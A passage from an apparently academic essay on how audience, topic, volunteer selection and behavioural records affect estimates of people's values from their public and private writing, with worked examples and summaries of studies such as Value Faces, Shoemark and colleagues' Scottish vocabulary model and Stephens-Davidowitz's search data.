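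Both situations seem to occur. Saddam's private audience consisted of ministers and generals, and the researchers who studied the tapes accept that he may have been performing for them. They suggest that something like a diary would be needed to avoid this. The restricted Instagram accounts look more like the second situation. Hogan reports that *Let me be at my funniest* (Kang and Wei, 2020) describes such an account as a second stage, where users are under pressure to present a different ideal self. Hogan thinks her own participants were more relaxed on their protected accounts.

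The same people may read both a person's private and public writing. Nine of the 11 fans Hogan interviewed said that most or all of the followers of their protected account also followed their public one. The fans feared that a stranger would find a post by searching for a word in it. A correction based on a list of followers would have missed this fear.

Public writing can also change how people see themselves. In Gonzales and Hancock's experiment, only the people who had presented themselves publicly as extroverted or introverted came to see themselves that way afterwards. If the same is true of values, some writers have a small gap between their public and private writing because they have come to believe what they post. Subtracting the average gap from their scores would then remove part of the values they actually hold.

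### Different topics in public and private

A fair comparison also needs the same subjects in both kinds of text, and this assumption fails in nearly every study. The participants in Liu and colleagues' study wrote more about leisure on Facebook and more about plans in their text messages. Jaidka and colleagues found that people disclosed more about family and personal concerns on Facebook and more about their needs and ambitions on Twitter. Hogan's fans kept their public accounts mostly to music and wrote about their jobs on the protected ones. (The researchers who studied Saddam largely avoided the problem by choosing material on foreign affairs and security from both sources.)

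Differences in topic can produce a gap between a writer's public and private scores even if she writes about each topic the same way in both settings. Suppose she scores 3 for achievement whenever she writes about work and 1 when she writes about anything else. Work is the topic of 60% of her public posts and 10% of her private messages.

| | Share about work | Average achievement score |
|---|---|---|
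| Public posts | 60% | 2.2 |
| Private messages | 10% | 1.2 |
| Private messages, reweighted to 60% work | 60% | 2.2 |

The raw gap is 1.0, and it disappears once the analyst gives the two sets of texts the same mix of topics. Whether the analyst should do this depends on why the topics differ. If the woman writes about work in public only because her colleagues are reading, the raw gap is a fair measure of the distortion. If she avoids the subject with her friends because it bores them, her private messages understate how much she cares about it, and subtracting 1.0 makes the estimate worse. The analyst can't tell which is true from the texts alone. Calculating the gap both ways would help, since a large difference between the results means that the correction depends mainly on why people choose their topics.

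Reweighting also requires that a person has some private messages on each subject they write about publicly, and many people probably don't. A man who posts about immigration every week may never have texted anyone about it. A large share of private messages, such as "ok, see you at six", also express hardly any values, so a few thousand words of them may contain little to compare.

### Who shares private text

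The third assumption is that people who hand over their private messages resemble those who don't. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study had to let an app record what they typed. Hogan recruited participants through her own contacts among fans, because people were more likely to trust someone they knew or had heard of, but two of the 11 still did not share their tweets. The students in the Cornell studies pasted in their own messages. Several participants in the Value Faces study withheld some of their chats.

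People whose private writing differs most from their public writing may be the least willing to share it. Suppose that half of a population has a gap of 0.2 between public and private scores, and the other half has a gap of 1.0. If 80% of the first half and 20% of the second agree to take part, the average gap is 0.36 among participants and 0.84 among those who refuse. The correction will mostly be applied to people like those who refused, because only their public text is available. It will therefore remove less than half of the distortion. Recruiting a larger sample in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the bias.

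Adjusting for age and gender would probably help a little. *Wearing Many (Social) Hats* (2017) compared the profiles of 116,998 people on several social networks and found that men and women, and people of different ages, adapted to each platform in different ways. These differences were mostly consistent across platforms, which suggests that a model could learn to correct for them. But everyone studied had listed their profiles together on a public web page, so the study left out people who hide the connection between their accounts. Two women of the same age may also have different things to hide, which a demographic adjustment can't account for.

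Records that someone else has seized or released, such as Saddam's tapes, are valuable because their subjects didn't volunteer for a study. When researchers do need volunteers, a program could score the messages on a person's own phone and send back only the scores, so that nobody else read the messages. Some people who would refuse to share their texts might agree to that, and researchers could compare the gaps between their private and public writing with those of people willing to share everything. If the more reluctant group had larger gaps, the correction for people who refuse altogether should probably be larger still. Installing the program would still be too risky for a dissident.

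## Platform and recipient data as a guide to the audience

Nearly every text comes with some record of where the writer posted it and who could see it. An analyst can use that record to estimate the audience and correct for it without asking the writer anything. This is useful because most people will never let a researcher read their private messages.

### Signals that stand in for an audience

| Signal | What it suggests about the readers | How it can mislead |
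|---|---|---|
| Platform | Colleagues on a professional network, hobbyists in a forum | People may use two platforms to talk to the same friend |
| Reply or broadcast | A reply has fewer readers than a post with a hashtag | A reply to a famous person may reach thousands |
| Account privacy | Only approved followers can read a protected account | The same people may follow the writer's public account |
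| Number and variety of followers | How many people could read a post, and from how many parts of the writer's life | The writer may be thinking of only a few of them |
| Anonymity | Relatives and employers can't identify the writer | A regular may have a reputation to protect under a pseudonym |
| Relationship to the recipient | A mother, a manager, a close friend | The label leaves out the writer's role and how well the two get on |

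The idea that speakers adapt to listeners they can't see is older than social media. Nguyen and colleagues describe the linguist Allan Bell's study of New Zealand newsreaders, who changed their style with the radio station even when they read the same news on the same day. Because the topic stayed the same, which it rarely does online, the effect of the audience was easier to separate from the effect of the topic.

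On Twitter, anyone browsing a hashtag can find a tweet that contains it. A tweet that begins with another user's name appears by default only to that user and to people who follow both accounts. Nguyen and colleagues report that people used more non-standard words in tweets that named another user and fewer in tweets with hashtags, as one would expect if they wrote more formally for larger audiences. They also cite evidence that people tend to add "#sarcasm" when they don't know their readers well. Jokes between close friends are therefore the least likely to be labelled, so software may take them literally.

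The contrast between replies and hashtags can also be a misleading guide to audience size. *Sí o no, què penses?* (2018) compared tweets by the same people during the debate over Catalan independence and found less Catalan in replies than in tweets with hashtags. Perhaps these users preferred Catalan for a wide audience. But some of them were replying to national figures, possibly to reach those figures' followers, so an analyst who labelled every reply as a message to a few people could have misjudged the intended audience.

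Messages in a group chat are also read by people they aren't addressed to. Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2025) call such people side-participants in *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding*. In 350,842 lines of television dialogue, characters spoke in a more social and less personal way when side-participants were present. Scriptwriters wrote those lines, so this is only indirect evidence about real groups.

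### Putting the signals into a multilevel model

A multilevel model is a regression for data that come in groups, such as many texts by each of many writers. For one text, it might look like this:

score = average + person + audience + topic + person-by-audience + noise

- The person term is how far someone's scores lie above or below other people's, whoever is reading.
- The audience term is how much a type of reader, such as colleagues, shifts the average writer's score.
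- The topic term does the same for the subject.
- The person-by-audience term is how much more or less than average this particular person shifts for that audience.

As with image concern, subtracting the average effect of an audience doesn't correct for differences in how people respond to it. To estimate those differences, the analyst needs texts that each person wrote for several audiences. The table uses invented variances of 1 for the person term, 0.5 for the person-by-audience term for each audience, and 2 for the noise in a single text. It assumes that the analyst has already removed the average effects of audience and topic, and that a person's shifts for different audiences are unrelated.

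| Texts by one person | Share of variance in their average score due to the person term |
|---|---|
| 20, all for colleagues | 0.63 |
| 200, all for colleagues | 0.66 |
| 20, divided between two audiences | 0.74 |
| 20, divided among four audiences | 0.82 |

Dividing the original 20 texts between two audiences helps more than collecting ten times as much text written for the same readers. But even with many audiences, the person term measures only someone's general level across the audiences in the data, including any exaggeration they use with all of them.

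Nobody knows how large these terms are for values. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that 72–74% of the variation in 26 text-based psychological scores was between posts by the same person, and 26–28% was between people. The larger figure includes measurement noise, as *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* argues that noise can't be the main explanation, partly because all 26 scores gave similar results. That similarity isn't very convincing evidence, since short posts would make almost any score noisy. The model behind the figures also had only a person term, so the remaining variation combines audience, topic, mood and error.

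### A worked example with Scottish words

Shoemark, Kirby and Goldwater (2017), in *Topic and audience effects on distinctively Scottish vocabulary usage in Twitter data*, fitted a model with terms for person, audience and topic. The model predicted whether a user would choose the Scottish or the standard form of 50 words, such as "masel" or "myself". Comparing the two forms avoids mistaking a change in subject matter for a change in word choice. For example, people might write "masel" less often in tweets with hashtags simply because they talk about themselves less there.

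Shoemark and colleagues studied one group of 10,103 people who had tagged tweets with a location in Scotland and another of 10,784 people who had used hashtags about the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that users were more likely to choose the Scottish form than in the comparison tweets. The comparison tweets were ordinary posts to all followers for the audience rows and everyday chatter for the topic rows.

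| Feature of the tweet | Location group | Referendum group |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with another user's name | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Names another user later on | 0.96 (not significant) | 0.63 |
| Contains a hashtag | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Is about lifestyle | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Is about politics | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Topic had similar effects in both groups, but hashtags and opening with a name each had opposite effects in the two groups. Shoemark and colleagues suspected that people using referendum hashtags were addressing fellow Scots and wanted to sound Scottish. They therefore separated independence from other political topics, but the audience effects stayed the same and they found no clear explanation. A correction for hashtags learned from the first group would have moved the second group's scores in the wrong direction.

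Without the topic term, hashtags had no clear effect in the referendum group. These users often used hashtags when writing about politics, where they chose fewer Scottish words, and this hid the hashtags' positive effect.

Shoemark and colleagues' model included a baseline for each user but applied the same audience effect to everyone in a group. They left out individual differences in that effect because they had too few observations of each user, even with 7.3 million word choices in total. Estimating these differences for values would probably be even harder, because a value score is noisier than a choice between two spellings.

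### Value Faces

Koo and colleagues used the most specific signal, the identity of the recipient. They tested their Value Faces system, whose profiles they treat as equally authentic, on 18 people who supplied 79 chat logs from iMessage, WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. Each log covered one person or group that the participant wrote to. The system works in four steps:

1. It divides a log into separate conversations wherever more than two hours pass between messages, and replaces names with labels.
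2. A language model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, reads each conversation and rates the participant on each of Schwartz's ten values. A rating of 1 means that the participant rejects the value or acts against it, and 5 means that they show it strongly. If a conversation contains no evidence about a value, the model records "no data".
3. The model gives the conversation a score from 0 to 100 for how revealing it is overall, and gives each rating a score from 0 to 100 for how much evidence supports it.
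4. The system takes a weighted average of the ratings for each value, which gives one profile per relationship.

The "no data" option keeps the model from treating unmentioned values as unimportant, as the model in Yun and colleagues' study did. In pilot tests without this option, models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up. The option also shows how little evidence there is for some values. The model could rate tradition in only 18% of conversations and universalism in 21%, compared with more than 94% for self-direction.

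The weight of each rating is

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight / 100) × confidence / 100

where insight is the score for the whole conversation and confidence is the score for the particular value. Suppose a long talk about a friend's illness has an insight score of 100 and gives a benevolence rating of 5 with a confidence of 80. Its weight is 0.8. A quick exchange about lunch has an insight score of 10 and gives a rating of 2 with a confidence of 50, so its weight is 0.14. The weighted average is 4.6, whereas a plain average would be 3.5.

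Koo and colleagues first tested whether the profiles differed between relationships. They built an average profile for each relationship from 70% of its conversations and then used the ratings alone to match other conversations to the relationship with the most similar profile. They matched 36.8% correctly, compared with 23.0% expected by chance, and did better than chance for 16 of the 18 participants. So the values people express vary with the relationship, although one conversation usually isn't enough to identify the relationship.

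This result doesn't show that the audience caused the differences. One participant's chats with a group of speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, scored high on achievement because the group talked about finishing fast. The language model had instructions to rate only the participant, but it also read the other people's messages for context, and these may have affected the ratings.

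The second test compared the profiles with participants' own impressions. Before seeing any results, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I show more achievement toward this person than toward that one". Of the non-neutral answers, 71.2% matched the system's result on the direction of the difference, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The system based these questions on up to ten of the largest statistically significant differences it found for each person. Koo and colleagues argue that people are poor judges of subtle differences in how they come across, so disagreement about small ones would be hard to interpret. That is reasonable, but it leaves the system's accuracy on ordinary differences unknown. Even on the differences it found clearest, participants who took a side disagreed with the system more than a quarter of the time. Chance may explain some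 of this. Someone with four chat logs has six pairs of relationships to compare on ten values. About three of these 60 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level even if there were no real differences.

In pilot sessions, several people admitted withholding conversations they thought too sensitive. If people express their values most strongly in such conversations, the profiles could make their relationships look more alike than they are. The logs also leave out calls and meetings; one participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important. The participants were mostly young (median age 19.5), educated and comfortable with technology.

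The choice of language model seems to matter less. In a check on the researchers' own chats, 12 models' ratings of the same conversation differed by 0.84 points on average. But the order of the values was similar across the models' average profiles, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81.

Value Faces combines the person, audience, topic and person-by-audience terms in each profile and is not designed to correct an estimate. To separate these terms, researchers would need data from many more people, with each relationship labelled by type, to learn how people in general write to a mother or a boss.

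Audience, role, platform and topic also tend to change together, so their effects are hard to separate. One participant talked to a friend on Discord but used iMessage mostly to arrange when they would meet. The reader was the same, so any difference between the two logs must have some other cause. A woman who showed a lot of self-direction in messages to her boss realized, when she reread them, that he let her choose her own path. The messages may reflect the greater freedom she had in that relationship rather than a wish to look independent.

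### Larger audiences and different communities

For most public writing, an analyst knows only how many followers someone has and perhaps how varied those followers are. Researchers studied status updates by 6,378 Facebook users from April 2010 to April 2011. They measured variety as the share of a user's friends who weren't friends with each other, adjusted for the number of friends.

People with more friends, or more varied ones, posted more often and changed their style less from month to month, though the number of friends made no clear difference to one of the three measures of style. This fits the idea that people who face many audiences at once settle on a style that suits all of them.

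The results for emotion are harder to explain. People with more friends used a higher proportion of positive emotion words, but people with more varied friends used a lower one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People with more varied friends also wrote more about themselves, perhaps because they ignored most of their readers and wrote for a few. Treating a large audience and a varied one as the same would miss this difference. The effects were small, however. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety went with a drop of about a tenth of a standard deviation in the share of positive words.

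Follower numbers are also hard to use in a multilevel model because they describe the writer rather than the text. If a man with 2,000 followers writes cheerfully, his audience may be the reason, or cheerful people may attract more followers. The Facebook researchers recorded each network only once, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. An analyst would need to track the same person's writing as their audience grew.

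Comparing the same people in different communities avoids part of this problem. In *Using word embeddings to analyse audience effects and individual differences*, Sepahpour-Fard, Quayle and colleagues (2023) studied parents on Reddit who posted both in a forum for all parents and in one for only mothers or only fathers. They inserted the writer's username into the middle of each comment and trained a program to place words that occur in similar contexts close together. Each username therefore ended up near the words its owner used, with a separate position for each forum.

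When writing among themselves, mothers wrote most about medical care, sleep, potty training and food, while fathers congratulated each other on births and commented on pictures of their children. In the mixed forum, both discussed most of these subjects to a similar extent, but fathers gave more advice about education. Mothers and fathers changed by about the same amount between forums.

A model that scored these comments for values might give a mother a higher score for concern about her children's safety when she wrote to other mothers. But Sepahpour-Fard and colleagues measured topics, not values, and each forum has its own customs about what to discuss. They also labelled the quarter of users whose two positions differed most as "high self-monitors", a psychological term for people who adapt to their audience. Some of those users may have had different questions to ask in the two forums,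 so the label can't be used to measure image concern.

### Readers the writer has in mind

All these signals describe who could read a text or who did, but people adapt their writing to the readers they imagine. In *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks*, Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues compared Facebook users' guesses about the size of their audience with the company's logs. On average, users guessed 27% of the true number.

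If all writers underestimated their audience by the same proportion, the error would do little harm, because a model fitted to real texts would learn how people write when they have 400 readers and think they have about 100. It causes more trouble when the proportion differs between writers, or when writers are wrong about who their readers are. In research summarized by De Wolf (2015), people mostly pictured friends and other close contacts and seldom considered strangers or casual acquaintances. Many job seekers also failed to think of future employers as readers. If a woman has forgotten that a manager follows her, an analyst who sees him among her followers may correct for caution she never showed.

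### Changes to a platform as natural experiments

A sudden change to a platform can affect the audience without any decision by the writers. Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, and the company then restored suspended accounts and dissolved its Trust and Safety Council. In *X-pressing Intimacy*, Pal, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined how people disclosed mental health problems before and after the purchase. They collected about 824,000 tweets in which people appeared to describe their own condition, along with 266,000 general tweets for comparison.

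A language model sorted the tweets by how much they revealed. Low-intimacy tweets only mentioned a condition, moderate ones described feelings or everyday difficulties, and high-intimacy ones gave detailed private accounts. The table shows how the share of each kind changed, in percentage points.

| Condition | Low | Moderate | High | Significantly different from general tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
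| Anxiety | +3.4 | −3.1 | −0.2 | No |
| Bipolar disorder | +1.7 | −1.2 | −0.5 | No |
| Borderline personality disorder | +13.6 | −13.4 | −0.2 | Yes |
| Depression | +5.1 | −4.9 | −0.2 | No |
| Suicidal thoughts or attempts | −0.8 | −1.3 | +2.0 | No |

The general tweets are a poor comparison because nearly all of them were already low in intimacy and could hardly become less intimate. The "No" entries therefore don't rule out a change. The result for borderline personality disorder may reflect more open users leaving rather than individuals becoming more guarded, because Pal and colleagues didn't follow the same people over time. They also compared almost five years before the purchase with about three months after it.

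Nobody asked these users who they thought was reading, which is the main gap for an audience correction. Some may have expected more hostile strangers, while others may have reacted to new rules or to what they saw other people posting. The results are consistent with a change in the perceived audience, but an analyst can't use them to determine how large that change was or how much it affected anyone's writing.

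The same platform, by then called X, later changed visibility more directly by hiding who liked a post from everyone except the post's author and the likers themselves. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) reports that users said they would be more willing to like controversial posts in private, but that likes on risky posts didn't change substantially over the next four weeks. Some users may not have heard about the change, so their imagined audience would have stayed the same. Clicking "like" also takes much less thought than writing, so the null result for likes may not apply to posts.

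### Choosing the readers at random

A researcher could isolate the effect of the audience by assigning readers at random. Suppose she asks 600 people to write several short texts each, and each text is randomly assigned to be read by a close friend, the writer's manager or a group of strangers. The texts for managers and those for friends would then come, on average, from the same kinds of people, in the same roles and on the same platform, so any systematic difference between them would be an effect of the audience. Because everyone would write for all three audiences more than once, she could also estimate how much people differ in their response to the audience, which Shoemark and colleagues could not do.

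She could set the topic for half the texts and let the writers choose it for the rest. With a set topic, the audience can change only the position a writer takes and how strongly they express it. If the gap between audiences is much larger when writers choose their own topics, most of the audience's effect comes from what they decide to write about. She should also ask the writers whom they had in mind, since some will forget about the manager.

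The Twitter, Facebook and chat studies didn't assign readers in this way. People in an experiment may write more carefully than usual because they know a researcher is watching. A platform could run a more natural version by randomly setting the default audience for new posts to friends or to everyone, and telling users which setting they had. Some people would change the setting, and those who choose to post publicly may differ from those who don't. The researchers would therefore have to compare everyone by the default they received, not the setting they ended up with.

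## Checking words against behaviour

An analyst who uses private messages and follower lists is still comparing words with other words. Behavioural records can show whether people who write warmly about helping strangers also help them. This check matters mainly because taking a job or buying a heat pump has consequences for the person who does it, and answering a survey question doesn't. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*. They cite evidence that people overstate what they would pay for things, and that people's reports of their own environmentally friendly behaviour correlate only moderately with what they do.

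Different records are useful for checking different values. Donations provide evidence about benevolence and universalism. Purchases may reflect concern for nature or a taste for luxury, and time-use records show how much of a week goes to work, worship or friends. Votes are less useful because ballots are secret and only totals for each area are available.

An analyst can correct for an audience by checking scores from different kinds of writing against the same behaviour. Suppose people who score 4 for benevolence in private messages give 2% of their income to charity, and people who score 3 give 1%. If people who score 4 in posts to colleagues give only 1%, those posts probably overstate benevolence by about a point. This works even if donations are an imperfect measure of benevolence, as long as they are equally imperfect for both groups and the two sets of text scores are equally noisy.

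### How closely behaviour follows values

The check's reliability depends on how strongly values are linked to behaviour, which differs a lot from value to value. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) report three studies of how strongly each of the ten values relates to common behaviours that express it.

| Relation to behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
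| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Their evidence suggests that social norms explain the differences. If nearly everyone visits a sick parent because the family expects it, the visits don't distinguish people who value benevolence from people who don't. This is unfortunate for an audience correction, since many writers probably exaggerate how much they value benevolence.

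Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that the link between a value and behaviour is stronger among people who rate the value as important. This held even for behaviour that circumstances constrain, such as how much people spend on clothes and shoes. Records of behaviour may therefore be better evidence that someone cares a great deal about a value than that someone cares little, though the behaviour in this study was self-reported. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, report that the links vary considerably across cultures and contexts, so a correction learned in one country may not work in another.

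A record also leaves out the motive. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it. One aim was to detect acts that serve opposite values in different people. One doctor may take an extra night shift to get promoted and another to help patients. Across many doctors the two motives cancel out, and hours worked appear unrelated to either value.

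### Values in Words

The best-known attempt to compare text and questionnaires by how well they predict behaviour is by Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*. They recruited 767 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person did three things, in random order:

- wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their life
- wrote for at least six minutes about everything they had done in the past week
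- filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire in which people rate 57 items as guiding principles in their lives

Software then looked for words that tended to occur together. It found 16 themes in the essays about values, such as faith, honesty and work, and 27 in the essays about the week, such as chores, gaming and petcare. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

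The questionnaire's ten values were linked to 6 of the 27 behaviour themes, and the values from the essays to 14. A link had to explain only 1% of the variation, which is a correlation of about 0.1. There were also more essay values than questionnaire values, so the essays had more chances of a link. Even so, chance would produce only two or three links for the essays, so most of the 14 are probably real.

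It is less clear what these results are evidence of, because both the values and the behaviours came from essays by the same person, and some of the same words counted towards both. "Child" belonged to a value theme about family and to a behaviour theme about family care, while "money" and "spend" belonged to a value theme about indulgence and to a behaviour theme about finances. A woman who likes to write about her children will score high on both family themes, however she spends her week. The values questionnaire did not benefit from this overlap. In the study's favour, answers to a closed questionnaire about recent behaviour corresponded very strongly with the essays, though those answers were also self-reported.

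Boyd and colleagues then turned to 130,828 Facebook users who had each written at least 200 words of status updates. They counted the value words from the first project and extracted about 30 new behaviour themes from the same updates, this time dropping any word that also belonged to a value theme. The questionnaire scores of the 1,260 users who had filled it in again had few links to the behaviour themes, while the values measured from text had many.

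Removing the shared words doesn't solve the problem, because people who write "God" and "church", which counted towards a value, will often also write "Lord" and "Jesus", which counted towards a behaviour. Some of the behaviour themes, such as severe weather and celebrities, are topics of conversation rather than things people do. The worst problem for an audience correction is that both scores came from the same public posts. A man who writes piously because his relatives are reading will seem both to hold religious values and to act on them.

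Boyd and colleagues concluded that questionnaires may be insufficient as ground truth for something as complex as values, and that researchers can obtain psychological ground truth from language instead. The first claim is persuasive, because people asked an open question described values that the questionnaire doesn't capture well, so a text-based estimate that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. But comparing text with text doesn't establish the second claim. That would require records of what the writers did besides write, such as the data on purchases and movements that Boyd and colleagues noted were becoming available.

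### Language models and what people do

Eleven years later, such tests are still rare. Kutzner and colleagues know of no one who has checked simulated survey respondents against behaviour outside laboratory tasks and economic games.

The most informative of these involves the 1,052 Americans whose interviews were used in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. In the newer *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate each person. The participants had also played five games for real money, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The last column shows how closely people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

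| What the model predicted | From demographics | From interview and surveys | The same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (accuracy) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality scores (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Choices in the games (average error) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

A two-hour interview with someone helped a capable model predict what else that person would say, but not how they would act in games involving money. The simulated players also chose the highest-earning option more often than real people did. That error presumably comes from how the model represents people in general, not from interviewees trying to impress the interviewer. The games are a limited test, since behaviour in them is only moderately related to behaviour outside the laboratory.

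A language model may also overstate how closely people's actions match their words. Kutzner and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which simulated respondents who believed a piece of misinformation almost always intended to share it, whereas in humans, belief and sharing are only moderately associated. An analyst who uses a model to guess someone's behaviour from their posts may get only a restatement of the posts.

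Results for personality are more encouraging. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models score people's traits from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores predicted daily behaviours and mental health outcomes. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, these included stress, social behaviour and whether someone had sought treatment. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* reports some support for adding a model's scores of interview answers to a questionnaire to improve predictions about work. Neither project measured values, and no published study appears to have used records of donations, purchases or votes to correct estimates of values from text.

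### Searches as a record of hidden views

Searches are useful for studying views that people conceal, because most people don't type a search to impress anyone. In *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, Stephens-Davidowitz (2014) set out to estimate how many votes Barack Obama had lost to racial prejudice, which many people won't admit to in a survey. For each of 196 American media markets, he measured the share of Google searches between 2004 and 2007 that contained a common slur against Black people. He then compared Obama's share of the vote in 2008 with that of John Kerry, the white Democrat who had run in 2004.

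Obama did worse relative to Kerry in areas where searches for the slur were more common. Stephens-Davidowitz estimates that prejudice reduced Obama's share of the national vote by 4.2 percentage points in 2008 and 4.0 in 2012, compared with what he would have received if the whole country had been like its most tolerant areas. These figures are 1.5 to 3 times as large as estimates from surveys. Votes for the House of Representatives showed no clear sign that the areas with more of these searches were turning against Democrats in general, which would have been another explanation. In polls from early 2008, white voters in those areas were also less put off by Hillary Clinton than by Obama.

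There is reason to trust searches more than survey answers, because people are usually alone when they search and nobody is surveying them. The word "porn" appeared in more American searches than "weather", but only about 20% of Americans said in a survey that they had watched a pornographic film in the past year.

The comparison with surveys also shows that people in different places conceal different amounts. In states where Kerry had done well, fewer white people told a survey that they would ban interracial marriage, but searches for the slur were about as common there as elsewhere. Stephens-Davidowitz suggests that prejudice is less acceptable among Democrats, so they hide it more. If he is right, a single national correction would leave the comparison between states as misleading as before.

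The method works for areas but not for individuals. Someone may search for a slur to find out about the word or to look up a lyric, and many prejudiced people never search for it. Over millions of searches, these errors matter less as long as they are about equally common everywhere. The share of searches that include "God" explains 65% of the variation in belief in God between states, even though the most common of these searches is for the video game *God of War*.

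### Correcting an average with a calibration sample

When records of behaviour exist for only some people, an analyst can use those people as a calibration sample for the rest. Suppose a language model scores the posts of 1,000 people for benevolence, with an average of 3.9. For another 200 people, the analyst has both posts and donation records, with the donations converted to the same scale. Their posts average 4.0 and their donations 3.4, so their posts overstate their benevolence by 0.6.

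corrected average = 3.9 + (3.4 − 4.0) = 3.3

The corrected average differs from 3.4 because the 200 also look slightly more benevolent in their writing than the others do. It also depends on how donations are converted to scores. If a stricter scale gave the same donations an average of 3.0, the corrected average would be 2.9.

Statisticians call this kind of estimate prediction-powered inference. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use a more general version with a weight, λ, on the model's scores:

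corrected average = λ × 3.9 + (3.4 − λ × 4.0)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the text out. If the 200 are a random sample from the same population, every weight gives the right answer on average, but some give more precise estimates. The table is for the case where text and behaviour scores both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Weight on text | Corrected average | 95% margin if text and behaviour correlate at 0.2 | At 0.8 |
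|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | ±0.19 | ±0.11 |
| 0.2 | 3.38 | ±0.14 | ±0.12 |
| 0 | 3.40 | ±0.14 | ±0.14 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the text, and even a well-chosen weight barely helps. This column is the more realistic one because many values relate only loosely to behaviour.

Krsteski and colleagues found much the same with real data. They had language models predict answers to one question about diet and two about economics and politics, then used 100 people's true answers to correct the predictions. Depending on the method, the uncorrected predictions missed the true average by 35% to 86%. With a well-chosen weight, the error fell to between 3% and 5%. But adding the predictions to the 100 human answers improved precision only as much as surveying 1 to 14 more people would have. With a weight of 1, the predictions reduced precision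 in every case. The true answers were survey responses, so the experiment supports the arithmetic but not the use of behaviour as a standard.

### Individuals, subgroups and unusual samples

As with image concern, subtracting an average gap corrects the group's average but not each person's score. If two women's posts both score 4.5, but one woman's giving matches a score of 4.4 and the other's matches a score of 2.9, subtracting the average gap of 0.6 puts both at 3.9.

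Estimates for groups can be wrong in the same way. If the gap is 0.2 for women and 1.0 for men, and the sample has equal numbers of each, the corrected average of 3.3 is accurate overall but 0.4 too low for women and 0.4 too high for men. Kutzner and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose subgroups before looking at the data and to report the worst result along with the average. They also warn that thirty people in a subgroup are too few to support a strong claim.

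A bigger danger, as with volunteers who share their private messages, is that the 200 people with records differ from everyone else. People often have a record because of the behaviour being studied, as when the 200 come from a charity's list of supporters. Suppose the gap between text and behaviour is 0.6 for them but 1.1 for the other 1,000. The true average for the 1,000 is then 2.8, so the corrected figure of 3.3 is half a point too high. The margin of error doesn't account for this, because it assumes a random sample. Counting everyone who isn't on the list as a non-donor would make the estimate too low, since some of them give cash or support another charity.

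The best protection is to draw people at random from the 1,000 and ask for their records, though some will refuse.

### Behaviour as a biased measure

Even with a perfect sample, the correction replaces a score for words with a score for behaviour, which depends on much besides values, including money. A cleaner who gives £20 may be making a greater sacrifice than a surgeon who gives £500. Dividing by income only partly corrects for this, because the cleaner has a smaller share of income left after rent.

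Opportunity matters as much. Kutzner and colleagues discuss a tariff that rewards people for charging electric cars when renewable power is plentiful. A household with its own charger can easily take part, but one that relies on public charging points may not be able to, however much it cares about the climate. Other people don't take up an offer because they have never heard of it or can't manage the paperwork. An analyst who read their inaction as indifference would lower the estimate of their values because they were poor or badly informed.

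Habit and weakness of will also distort the behavioural record. A father may sincerely value time with his children but spend every evening on his phone, so an estimate based on his time use would understate how much he values it. As with the smokers who keep trying to quit, whether this is an error depends on what the estimate is meant to measure.

Visible acts also have an audience, as when the donors in Bonn had to read out their choices to a committee. If concern for appearances inflates both a person's posts and their public donations, the gap between them will be too small, and so will the correction. Anonymous gifts and searches are safer evidence than a name on a donor wall.

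Kutzner and colleagues accept most of these problems and call behaviour "the least bad criterion". That seems right for their purpose, predicting what people will do. It is less obvious for estimating values, because an act is only further evidence of what a person values. They also point to theories that help in choosing records of behaviour. According to these, words and deeds agree best when acting is neither so easy that almost everyone does it nor so hard that almost nobody can. A record of volunteering a few hours a month might therefore be more useful than a signature on a petition or a career in aid work.

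No record of behaviour will help much when a person is under coercion. A dissident who praises the regime in public probably also attends its rallies and votes when officials are watching the polling station. Her behaviour matches her posts, so an analyst who compared them would see no reason to correct the estimate of her values.

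## What happened when questionnaires were corrected for social desirability

Subtracting an average gap leaves people in the same order, so an analyst who wants to rank individuals needs to know how much each of them exaggerates. Psychologists have tried to measure this since at least the 1940s. They ask extra questions designed to catch people who describe themselves too favourably, then use the answers to correct the rest of the questionnaire. This is the longest-running attempt at anything like an audience correction, and the results have mostly been disappointing.

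### How the scales work

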